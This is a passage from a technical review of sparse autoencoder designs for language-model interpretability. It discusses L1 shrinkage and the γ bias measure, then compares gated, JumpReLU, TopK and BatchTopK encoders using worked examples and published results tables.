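Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x can be a misleading measure of shrinkage, because x̂ can also be shorter than x when the dictionary lacks a direction. Suppose x is (1, 1) on half of all inputs and (1, −1) on the other half, and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The best reconstruction is always (1, 0), which has length 1, while the inputs have length 1.41, even though the latent's value is exactly right.

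Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead look for the single factor that, applied to every reconstruction, would bring the reconstructions closest to their inputs. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, is one divided by that factor. Minimising the average of ‖sx̂ − x‖² over s gives s = E[x̂·x] / E‖x̂‖², where E is an average over inputs, so

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

In the example with the missing direction, both averages are 1 and so is γ. For the single latent that has value 0.5 when it should have 1, γ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A γ below 1 means that scaling the reconstructions up would reduce the error, and a γ above 1 means that scaling them down would. Training code rarely logs E[x̂·x], but it can be computed from quantities that are usually logged:

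E[x̂·x] = ½(E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖²)

The first version of the paper had an incorrect formula for γ, which gave about 0.58 instead of 0.5 for the single latent above. The reader who pointed this out also raised a deeper objection, that the usual measures of shrinkage might be picking up something other than the effect of the L1 penalty. If two vectors have the same length but point in slightly different directions, shortening either one brings it closer to the other. Training would therefore favor short reconstructions in any imperfect SAE, with or without an L1 penalty.

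Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that this was why they had used γ instead of the ratio of lengths. They corrected the formula and noted that the mistake had no effect when γ is exactly 1, so their main comparison still held. Their revised paper adds that when γ = 1,

E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖²

For example, if an unbiased SAE has a squared error equal to 20% of the inputs' squared length, its reconstructions have 80% of that squared length, or about 89% of the length. The reply is correct because γ equals 1 whenever the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction on average, however large the error is.

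γ has other limits. It is one number for the whole SAE, so interference that inflates some latents can cancel shrinkage in others. The decoder bias also counts towards x̂. If the mean activation vector accounts for 90% of the inputs' squared length and the bias reproduces it exactly, halving everything else still gives a γ of 0.97. Subtracting the bias from both x̂ and x before computing γ would give 0.5.

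On a one-layer language model and on the larger Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1 SAEs and close to 1 for gated ones. On the one-layer model, it fell further as λ rose. Their results for L1 SAEs on Google's Gemma-7B are messier. These six come from layer 20 of its residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to:

| λ | L0 | Latents still in use | γ |
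|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 10.4 | 93% | 0.773 |
| 0.00009 | 16.0 | 99% | 0.810 |
| 0.00004 | 46.4 | 99.9% | 0.874 |
| 0.00003 | 39.1 | 36% | 1.019 |
| 0.000015 | 50.3 | 9% | 2.179 |
| 0.00001 | 124.8 | 12% | 0.997 |

When nearly all latents are in use, γ rises as λ falls, as the derivation predicts. In the last three SAEs most latents had died, so a γ near 1 is poor evidence that a lower λ fixed the shrinkage. The value of 2.179 means the reconstructions were more than twice as large as they should have been, which L1 shrinkage cannot explain. At another site, the output of layer 13's MLP, γ was only 0.858 even with an average of 610 latents active per input.

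### Re-optimising the active values

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in the latent values. They ran the encoder on an input and recorded which latents were active. Holding that set and the decoder fixed, they then adjusted the active values, keeping them positive, to minimise the squared error. If L1 has shrunk the values, this adjustment should raise them. In the example with two overlapping latents, it would move the values from 0.69 and 1.69 back to 1 and 2.

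The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the adjustments were also smaller. In both, the adjustments improved reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. The original TopK values were therefore also wrong, but not consistently too high or too low. A one-layer encoder might produce such errors when interference raises some values and lowers others.

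The test cannot recover a feature that the penalty has set to zero. It may also raise an active latent's value to partly compensate for a missing latent, even if the penalty didn't shrink that value. TopK SAEs can miss latents too, so the difference between the two designs is better evidence of shrinkage than the ReLU result alone.

Re-optimising the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly found that rescaling and shifting the values of a frozen L1 SAE recovered only a small part of the gated design's advantage. An L1 penalty therefore seems to affect which latents an SAE selects, or the directions it learns, as well as the values.

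### Which latents shrink most

The derivation for one latent predicts that shrinkage removes a larger fraction of a weak feature's magnitude than of a strong one's, and that shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature is active. Wright and Sharkey (2024) tested both predictions. Their toy case, a single feature that equals 1 on some inputs and 0 on the rest, gives the same shift of λ/2 as the derivation.

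They trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. They divided the squared error by 512 and used a λ of 0.002, so the predicted shift is 0.512. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of their inputs in the first five layers and over 99% in the last. Since these are ratios of lengths, imperfect reconstruction probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

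To repair the SAEs, they gave each latent a scaling factor and continued training without the sparsity penalty. Training any part of the encoder made the codes much denser, so they froze the encoder, which meant each input still activated the same latents as before. Training the scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6%. Running the model on reconstructions had increased its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the scaling factors removed 16% of that increase. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. The decoder directions hardly moved, and their average cosine similarity to the original directions was 0.98.

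A scaling factor cannot fully undo a constant shift. If strengths of 1 and 3 have shrunk to 0.5 and 2.5, the best single factor is 1.23, which gives 0.62 and 3.08. Adding the constant back would work better in this case, but neither method can recover a feature whose latent is inactive.

The learned scaling factors matched only one of the two predictions. In layer 5, latents with weaker average values needed larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the average value. However, latents that activated more often also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, where the derivation predicts none. Controlling for the other variable weakened the two correlations to −0.50 and 0.65, so neither fully accounts for the other.

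Wright and Sharkey expected frequency to matter in a different way. When a latent's feature is rare, interference causes a larger share of its activations, and this noise lowers the values a regression fits. But this error arises in the encoder, which they had frozen, and it would affect rare latents more than frequent ones. A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that frequent latents are active alongside many others, so their shrinkage depends more on overlapping directions.

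### Whether shrinkage and dead latents have a common cause

L1 SAEs also tend to accumulate dead latents, which never activate. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that both shrinkage and dead latents come from using an L1 penalty with a dictionary of strongly overlapping directions.

Chaudhry and colleagues treat the encoder as a fast approximation to sparse coding with an L1 penalty. When two active directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best code. For two unit directions with inner product c, the code can change by up to 1/√(1 − c) times as much as the input, which is 1.6 times for c = 0.6 and 10 times for c = 0.99. A one-layer encoder with moderate weights cannot reproduce such rapid changes. They propose that training pushes the pre-activations of the affected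 latents below zero, where a ReLU has no gradient and the latents cannot recover. Overlap also requires a larger λ to keep correlated latents off, which increases shrinkage.

Their theorems are about the best code, so it remains a conjecture that an unstable code leads to dead latents during training. Their description of the L1 code as discontinuous also overstates the problem, because the best code changes continuously wherever it is unique, though possibly very steeply.

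Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁Σwᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖²

The λ₂ term limits how fast the best code can change. At the paper's value of λ₂, 0.0001, the bound still allows the code to change by up to about 35 times as much as the input. The weight wᵢ decreases as the running average of latent i's value increases. For a single latent, the best value is (a − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂), so a small weight removes most of the L1 shrinkage, and the λ₂ term shrinks the value by only about 0.02%.

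The averages depend on both how strongly and how often a latent activates. A latent with value 10 on one input in a thousand has the same average as one with value 0.1 on one input in ten, so a rare feature can receive a heavy penalty even when it is strong. The paper's formula for the weights gives very active latents smaller penalties. This contradicts its explanation that fewer latents die because very active ones receive larger penalties, leaving room for the others.

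Chaudhry and colleagues compared their elastic net design with TopK on a planted dictionary of 1,024 strongly overlapping directions in 256 dimensions, on Pythia-70M, and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the elastic net result first and the TopK result second.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dictionary | 32 | 41% / 97% | 0.67 / 0.55 |
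| Pythia-70M | 16 | 7% / 2% | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 1% / 14% | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 3% / 12% | 0.85 / 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 55% / 88% | 0.20 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 39% / 80% | 0.47 / 0.66 |

The elastic net usually had fewer dead latents, but it explained less variance on both language models. The TopK SAEs also lacked the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents. Gao and colleagues used that loss and initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, and only 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about TopK as people usually train it.

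The evidence on shrinkage is weaker. On Pythia-70M, ordinary L1 SAEs lost about 25% of the signal's magnitude at an L0 of about 22. At an L0 of about 128, the elastic net lost 12% and TopK lost 5%. The measure is the sum of the absolute entries of x̂ divided by the same sum for x, so it has the same weakness as a ratio of lengths. On the planted dictionary, this ratio was at least 0.996 for both designs, even though they left a third or more of the variance unexplained. The ratio was probably this high because all the planted directions shared a large common component.

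L1 cannot be the only cause of dead latents, because TopK has no L1 penalty and 97% of its latents still died on the planted dictionary. The experiments better support the narrower claim that overlapping directions make latents more likely to die under several designs when nothing in training revives them.

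## Separating detection from magnitude: gated and JumpReLU designs

An SAE's encoder must detect whether a feature is present and estimate how strong it is. A ReLU encoder uses the same bias for both, whereas gated and JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a cut-off that doesn't change its value when it is active.

### An example with interference

Suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is present, and other features can contribute as much as 0.6 to its latent's pre-activation when it is absent. A ReLU with a bias of −0.6 removes the false activations but returns 0.4 instead of 1 when the feature is present. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 and no bias also removes them but returns 1 when the feature is present.

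The threshold makes the latent miss real contributions below 0.6. It also misses the feature at strength 1 whenever interference lowers the pre-activation by 0.4 or more. The ReLU with a bias of −0.6 misses the same inputs, so JumpReLU's only advantage here is in the values it outputs, and interference still affects those.

In the paper that introduced gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a version of this example with random interference. The feature is present half the time. The pre-activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A cut-off at 0 leaves the latent on for half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the cut-off to 1 reduces this to 16% and misses only 2% of the inputs that have the feature.

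They describe this as an untested aid to intuition, and say that making the feature rarer would not change the qualitative picture. But rarity does limit how useful any threshold can be, because a rare feature has to be much better separated from interference than a common one. If the feature were present on 1% of inputs, nearly 80% of the latent's activations would be false even at the best threshold.

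### The gated encoder

A gated encoder computes two pre-activations for each latent. Leaving out the subtraction of the decoder bias, which the other biases can absorb, they are

gate: u = w·x + b_gate

magnitude: v = ρ(w·x) + b_mag

The latent's value is v if both u and v are positive, and 0 otherwise. Both paths use the same encoder direction w, and the positive factor ρ lets them differ in scale. Because the paths share w, this design adds only two numbers per latent to an ordinary ReLU SAE, whereas a second encoder matrix would make the SAE about 50% larger.

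With shared directions, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on v. The gate is open when w·x > −b_gate. Multiplying by ρ and adding b_mag turns this into

v > b_mag − ρb_gate

So the latent is a JumpReLU applied to v, with θ = b_mag − ρb_gate. Setting ρ = 1, b_gate = −0.6 and b_mag = 0 gives the threshold of 0.6 from the example. If θ is negative, the magnitude path's ReLU sets the cut-off at zero and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU latent.

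### Training the gate

A gate is either open or closed, so a small change in its weights almost never changes its output, and a penalty on that output would give no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation. On its own, this penalty would only push gates shut, so they add a second reconstruction that uses the gate values:

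‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ ReLU(uᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(u))‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss, and the third requires the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct x as well. This third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient trains the encoder without changing the dictionary. Running the decoder again raises the compute for each training step by 50%, but total training time usually rises by less because much of that time is spent producing or loading the activation vectors.

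The second and third terms together are the loss of an L1 SAE. For a single feature of strength a, minimizing them gives a gate pre-activation of u = a − λ/2, the same shrinkage as before. With λ = 1.2 and a = 1, u is 0.4. This is positive, so the gate is open, and the magnitude path can return 1 because its output isn't penalized. Gated SAEs therefore keep L1's effect on which latents are on but remove most of its effect on their values.

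*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* keeps this loss but lets latents take negative values. Each gate has two learned thresholds, one on either side of zero, and is closed between them. The latent is positive above the upper threshold and negative below the lower one, so one decoder direction can represent both ends of a scale.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they compared them on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. They gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to equalise training compute. Their main measure of fidelity was loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on reconstructions. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original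 activations, and 0% means no better than with zeros in their place.

At many sites, gated SAEs needed about half the L0 to reach the same loss recovered. The preprint mentions one MLP or residual site in Gemma-7B where they did not do better. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), claims an improvement at every site. Loss recovered failed as a measure at one attention site in Gemma-7B, where scores rose above 100%. Replacing the activations there with their average improved the model's predictions on the text used, so a high score was not evidence of a good reconstruction.

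Twelve raters, all authors or colleagues, judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. They scored a latent 0 if they could not interpret it, 1 for "maybe" and 2 if they could. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.060 on a one-sided test. Most of the difference came from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. For the residual stream it was −0.07. These results are reasonable evidence that gated latents are at least as easy to interpret, but they only weakly suggest that gated latents are easier.

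Anthropic reproduced the improvement in reconstruction over L1 SAEs in June 2024, and found no discernible difference between designs when its researchers scored 100 latents blind. The scorers did not see the latents' weak activations, because their pattern would have revealed the design. The raters in the earlier study also concentrated on each latent's strongest activations. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about weak activations, which a threshold changes most.

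An ablation study on the one-layer model varied the parts of the gated design. Giving the two paths separate encoder directions made results slightly worse, despite the extra freedom. Removing the scale factor ρ also made them slightly worse. Letting the third loss term train the decoder worsened results too, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues took as support for preventing the L1 penalty from influencing the dictionary.

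In the later JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a second version of the gated SAE in which the third term also trained the decoder and the penalty weighted each gate value by the length of its decoder direction. This version performed about as well as the original and no longer needed periodic resets of dead latents. A gated SAE can therefore work without freezing the decoder, though freezing may help with the original penalty.

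### Correcting the magnitudes alone

Gated SAEs could have done better only because they avoid shrinkage. To test this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took L1 SAEs already trained on the one-layer model and froze their weights. For each latent, they trained a scale factor and a shift, which they applied to the frozen pre-activations to produce new magnitudes. The resulting SAE had the same architecture as a gated one, but its encoder directions, decoder directions and choice of active latents all came from L1 training.

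The correction removed the shrinkage, bringing γ close to 1, but closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered. Poor magnitude estimates therefore explain little of the gated SAEs' advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated training also produces better encoder and decoder directions.

The experiment supports that conclusion but does not quite rule out other explanations. The frozen L1 SAE kept its original cut-offs, so it could not discard the many weak activations that L1 SAEs tend to have, which raise L0 while adding little to the reconstruction. The paper acknowledges that pruning them might close some of the gap. A fairer test of the directions would hold both sets fixed and let the cut-offs change. Gated dictionaries also kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels when an optimisation algorithm replaced both encoders, which is some separate evidence that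 the dictionary itself is better.

### Training a threshold directly

JumpReLU SAEs drop the gate and its two extra loss terms. They learn each latent's threshold by penalising the number of active latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

However, this loss gives the thresholds no gradient. If a latent has a threshold of 0.6 and a pre-activation of 0.9, raising the threshold to 0.61 changes neither the code nor the loss. The same is true of almost every input.

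The average loss over all inputs does change, though, because some inputs have pre-activations between 0.6 and 0.61. Raising the threshold turns the latent off for those inputs, which saves λ each time but alters the squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the derivative of the average loss with respect to θ is

p(θ) × (E[I | pre-activation = θ] − λ), where I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and I is the increase in squared error from turning the latent off. For an input exactly at the threshold, x̂ includes half of the latent's contribution. Training should raise the threshold when activations near it reduce the error by less than λ on average, and lower it when they reduce the error by more.

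Suppose every borderline activation is real and free of interference. Turning one off then raises the error by θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, in agreement with the proximal derivation. Now suppose that only a share q are real and the rest are pure interference. Turning off a false activation lowers the error by θ², so the average increase is (2q − 1)θ². With λ = 0.18, a threshold of 0.6 is stable only if 75% of borderline activations are real. The L0 penalty therefore sets a stricter threshold than the point where a borderline activation is equally likely to be real or false.

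When a feature follows a thresholded ray and interference is small, no pre-activations fall in the gap. The formula's p(θ) is therefore zero there, and moving the threshold within the gap does not change the loss.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to estimate the derivative from a batch. The forward pass uses the exact jump, but the backward pass substitutes an artificial gradient for it. Each input whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold contributes (I − λ)/ε, and all other inputs contribute nothing. Averaging these contributions over the batch is a form of kernel density estimation, which estimates the density at a point from nearby samples. The bandwidth, ε, is the width of the window around the threshold.

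A narrow window contains few inputs, so the estimate is noisy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used ε = 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of them explained that even for frequent latents, hardly any of the 4,096 inputs in a batch fell inside the window. Training still worked, probably because each step moves the thresholds only slightly and the noise averages out. Larger batches didn't noticeably help, nor did changing the window's shape.

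A wide window causes bias. Suppose a feature contributes either 1 or nothing, and interference puts its latent's pre-activation at 0.2 when the feature is absent. Any threshold between 0.2 and 1 is equally good. With θ = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, no inputs fall in the window, so the threshold doesn't move. With ε = 1, the window runs from 0.1 to 1.1 and includes every input. If the SAE reconstructs all of them exactly, I is zero and each input contributes −λ/ε, so training pushes the threshold up towards 1 for no benefit. A little negative interference can then turn the latent off when it should be on.

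In this recipe, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the reconstruction loss alone trains the encoder and decoder weights. The published pseudo-code stores the logarithm of each threshold to keep the threshold positive. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero first, because they could otherwise fall inside the window of a latent whose threshold is below ε/2.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

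Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on residual stream, MLP output and attention output activations from three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They mainly measured how much the language model's prediction loss increased when SAE reconstructions replaced the original activations.

At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently beat the gated design and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five raters judged 405 latents and found those from the three designs similarly interpretable. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's values. The designs' average scores differed slightly, but scores varied far more within each design. Even a JumpReLU SAE with random weights averaged clearly above zero, so the raw scores overstate how much the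 explanations capture.

JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs seems to come more from the penalty than from the activation function. In reply to another question, the JumpReLU author recalled, without published numbers, that replacing L0 with L1 while keeping JumpReLU gave a worse trade-off, roughly level with the gated design. This fits the fact that a gated SAE with shared directions is already a JumpReLU SAE at inference.

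The comparison is thorough for one model, and the paper reports similar preliminary results on the Pythia models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs for Gemma 2, adopted the same loss and estimator. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* did too, but it cites the earlier results as part of its reason for choosing JumpReLU, so its choice isn't an independent replication of them.

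### Later changes to the recipe

One early variation lets the user set the sparsity in advance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with

λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

and found that the trained SAEs ended up close to the target, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made a more substantial revision in *Circuits Updates*, keeping the JumpReLU activation but replacing the L0 count with a smooth penalty, Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖). Each term is zero when the latent is off and approaches 1 as its value grows, so the sum approximates L0 but still has a gradient. They scale the activation vectors to an average length of √n. On that scale, with their suggested penalty weight of 20, the penalty shrinks a single latent by about 0.05 at a value of 1 and by almost nothing at 2, whereas L1 would shrink both by the same amount.

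Three other changes affect how the thresholds and weights learn:

- The penalty trains the encoder and decoder weights as well as the thresholds.
- The bandwidth is 2. For vectors with 4,096 entries, this corresponds to about 0.03 on the scale of the original recipe, or 30 times the original bandwidth.
- A small extra loss raises the pre-activations of latents that are off, which greatly reduces the number of dead latents.

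They also increase the penalty weight gradually throughout training and choose initial biases that turn on about 10,000 latents per input. They warn that they did not extensively test these choices individually.

The two groups disagree about whether the sparsity penalty should train only the thresholds or the other weights too. The JumpReLU paper reported that training the other weights with the penalty worked less well, while Anthropic made it part of its standard recipe. Both could be right, since many other settings differ.

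*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a researcher who had used both the original recipe and Anthropic's, strongly favours Anthropic's. With the original, L0 barely moved for the first billion tokens and training took about two billion. The original recipe also never worked in a toy model. With Anthropic's, L0 responded quickly to the penalty weight, and in a toy model it tended to settle at the true number of active features over a range of weights. The original's narrow window could explain the slow start, since a threshold can't move until pre-activations fall near it. But this is one user's experience, and the original paper reports that its settings transferred well between models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which grew out of the same work as the post, also uses Anthropic's recipe.

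### Signs of a badly placed threshold

A threshold that is too high removes weak but real activations, which can be seen only in the latent's pre-activations. One test is to check by hand how many inputs with pre-activations just below the threshold contain the feature. If nearly all do, the threshold is cutting off real activations, and if few do, it is mostly excluding interference. For an SAE trained with the L0 penalty, a numerical check is to average 2θ d·(x − x̂) over inputs with pre-activations very close to the threshold, counting half of the latent's contribution in x̂. If the average is far above λ, lowering the threshold would reduce the loss.

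If a latent's threshold is too low, interference often activates it, and the latent becomes dense. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. When such latents have large values, an L0 penalty discourages them less than an L1 penalty does.

Anthropic's 2024 replication shows that the count depends heavily on where one draws the line:

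| Design | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The gated SAE had fewer latents than the L1 SAE above the 1% line, but almost 14 times as many above the 0.1% line.

Dense latents are easy to overlook in average scores because they are rare. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents were active on over 10% of tokens. That is at most 79 out of 131,000, so a random sample of 1,000 latents would contain fewer than one on average. Yet 79 latents that were each active on 10% of tokens would add about 8 to L0. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly criticize the usual interpretability averages, and try weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

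High density doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct one direction in the residual stream. When they removed the space spanned by these latents and retrained the SAE, fewer new dense latents appeared. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together. Non-negativity would produce such pairs at any threshold if the model used both ends of a direction on many tokens.

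For the same reason, a penalty on dense latents could do harm. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that the penalty might split a real, frequently used subspace into rarer latents, which would improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary away from the model's features. A safer first step is to raise a dense latent's threshold after training and measure the squared error. If interference causes most of the latent's weak activations, the error should hardly rise and may even fall.

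Thresholds can also be wrong because training failed to move them to the right place. The JumpReLU author suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. The right setting also varies between datasets. For planted dictionaries, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) had to retune the original recipe, raising both the initial threshold and the bandwidth from 0.001 to 1. Training again with half and double the bandwidth shows whether L0 and the number of dense latents depend on it.

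Thresholds can also lag behind other changes during training. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained to a target L0 of 256 with random noise added to their pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 overshot the target by 30%. Comparisons between JumpReLU SAEs should therefore use the L0 each one reached rather than the target, since a difference in reconstruction may only reflect a difference in the number of active latents.

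## Fixing the number of active latents: TopK, BatchTopK and the choice of k

With an L1 or L0 penalty, the user sets a penalty weight and finds out after training how sparse the codes are. TopK lets the user set the sparsity directly, by keeping only the k largest pre-activations for each input. Its main loss includes only the squared error, so no sparsity penalty pulls the remaining values towards zero, and Gao and colleagues found no systematic shrinkage in them.

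A latent outside the top k for an input receives no gradient from that input, so a latent that never enters the top k never improves. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their auxiliary loss trains the dead latents with the highest pre-activations to reconstruct the error, x − x̂. Bussmann and colleagues give the usual settings as 512 dead latents and a loss weight of 1/32.

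### Two inputs with k = 3

Suppose a dictionary has six perpendicular directions, plus a seventh that has an inner product of 0.2 with the first and is perpendicular to the rest. Encoder rows equal decoder directions and there are no biases. One input contains features 1 and 2, at strengths 2 and 1.5. Another contains features 1 to 6, at strengths 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Neither input contains feature 7, but interference from feature 1 gives latent 7 a pre-activation of 0.4 on both.

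| | Input with two features | Input with six features |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pre-activations | 2, 1.5, 0.4 | 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.4 |
| TopK keeps (k = 3) | 2, 1.5, 0.4 | 2, 1.8, 1.5 |
| Squared error | 0.16 | 3.08 |
| BatchTopK keeps (average k = 3) | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 1.64 |

On the simpler input, TopK fills its third slot with interference. This barely affects the reconstruction, but it makes the seventh latent active on an input without its feature. On the other input, TopK drops three real features, including one three times as strong as that interference. An inactive TopK latent is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent, especially on complicated inputs.

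Latents are selected by the size of their pre-activations, not by how much each would improve the reconstruction. If the dictionary also had a near-duplicate of the first direction, with an inner product of 0.95, its latent would have a pre-activation of 1.9 on both inputs. On the second input, it would displace a real feature while adding mostly redundant information.

Even so, TopK's latents seem to have fewer spurious activations than ReLU's overall. Gao and colleagues automatically generated short token patterns to describe latents. At a similar L0, the share of activations these patterns covered was over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

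### Sharing the budget across a batch

BatchTopK keeps the N × k largest pre-activations across a batch of N inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. If the two inputs above form a batch and k = 3, the six largest values are 2, 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2. The simpler input gets two latents and the other gets four, which cuts the total squared error from 3.24 with TopK to 1.64. Some error remains because the inputs have four features on average, so k = 3 is too small. With k = 4, BatchTopK would reconstruct both inputs exactly, while TopK would still miss two features.

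If the six-feature input instead shared its batch with a copy of itself, the six activations kept would be 2, 1.8 and 1.5 from each copy, and the latent at 1.2 would be off. With thousands of inputs per batch, the cut-off varies much less than in this example.

Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence on the batch after training by using a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest surviving value in each of several batches. For the two small batches above, the threshold would be (1.2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.35. With a fixed threshold, the average number of active latents (L0) can differ from k, so users need to measure it on their own data.

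### One threshold or many

At inference, BatchTopK and JumpReLU latents both have half-space receptive fields, but BatchTopK's latents share one threshold, which works badly for some features. If the threshold is 1 and a feature only reaches strengths of 0.6 to 0.9, its latent would never activate with a unit encoder row and no bias. A bias of 0.5 would make it activate but would also add 0.5 to every value. A JumpReLU latent with its own threshold of 0.4 would avoid both problems.

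This limitation depends on the decoder directions having unit length. If their lengths can vary, doubling a latent's encoder row and halving its decoder direction has the same effect as halving its threshold, without changing its contribution to x̂.

*Sparse but Wrong* compared BatchTopK SAEs, trained with unit-length directions, with JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2b, and its results fit this account. Encoder biases varied much more between latents in the BatchTopK SAEs than in the JumpReLU SAEs, as expected if the biases partly compensated for the shared threshold. JumpReLU's thresholds also spread further apart as L0 rose.

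In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK generally had lower squared error and language model prediction loss than TopK. The number of latents it used on a single input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and lower prediction loss than JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was always lower, but its prediction loss was lower only at k = 16. The JumpReLU baseline may have been undertrained, because it used the original narrow bandwidth of 0.001 and was trained on one billion tokens. One user of that recipe reported that L0 took about that many tokens to start changing. The paper did not test interpretability.

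Later comparisons of BatchTopK and JumpReLU show no consistent winner. On the planted dictionary of *SynthSAEBench*, the two identified features almost equally well at an L0 of 20 and 25. At an L0 of about 380, *ClasSAE* (2026) reports that JumpReLU explained 98.6% of the variance, BatchTopK 97.3% and TopK 97.0%, but BatchTopK used the largest share of its latents (71%, against 58% for JumpReLU and 46% for TopK). BatchTopK's clearest advantage over JumpReLU is that users can choose its L0 without tuning a penalty weight.

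### Why sparsity rewards merging

The sparsity level also affects which directions an SAE learns. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at strength 1, so that x = (1, 1). Two separate latents give an L1 of 2 and an L0 of 2. A single diagonal latent with value √2 gives the same reconstruction with an L1 of about 1.41 and an L0 of 1, so both penalties favour the merged latent. TopK with k = 1 also favours it, because only one of the separate latents could be active, which would leave a squared error of 1.

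If the two features never occur apart, merging them is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in the activation vectors shows that there are two. But merging can also lower the training loss when they do sometimes occur apart, and then it is a problem. In *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* (2024), Demian Till argued that an SAE with three latents might use one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, leaving none for a rarer feature 3. A ReLU encoder can implement this when every active feature has strength 1. The pre-activations would be x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and √2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and exactly one of them is positive for each of the three inputs (feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together).

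Under the single-latent formula from the L1 derivation, with λ = 0.5 and all strengths at 1, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.23 each time the pair occurs. Having no latent for feature 3 raises it by 0.56 each time that feature occurs. The swap therefore lowers the overall loss if the pair is more than about 2.4 times as common as feature 3.

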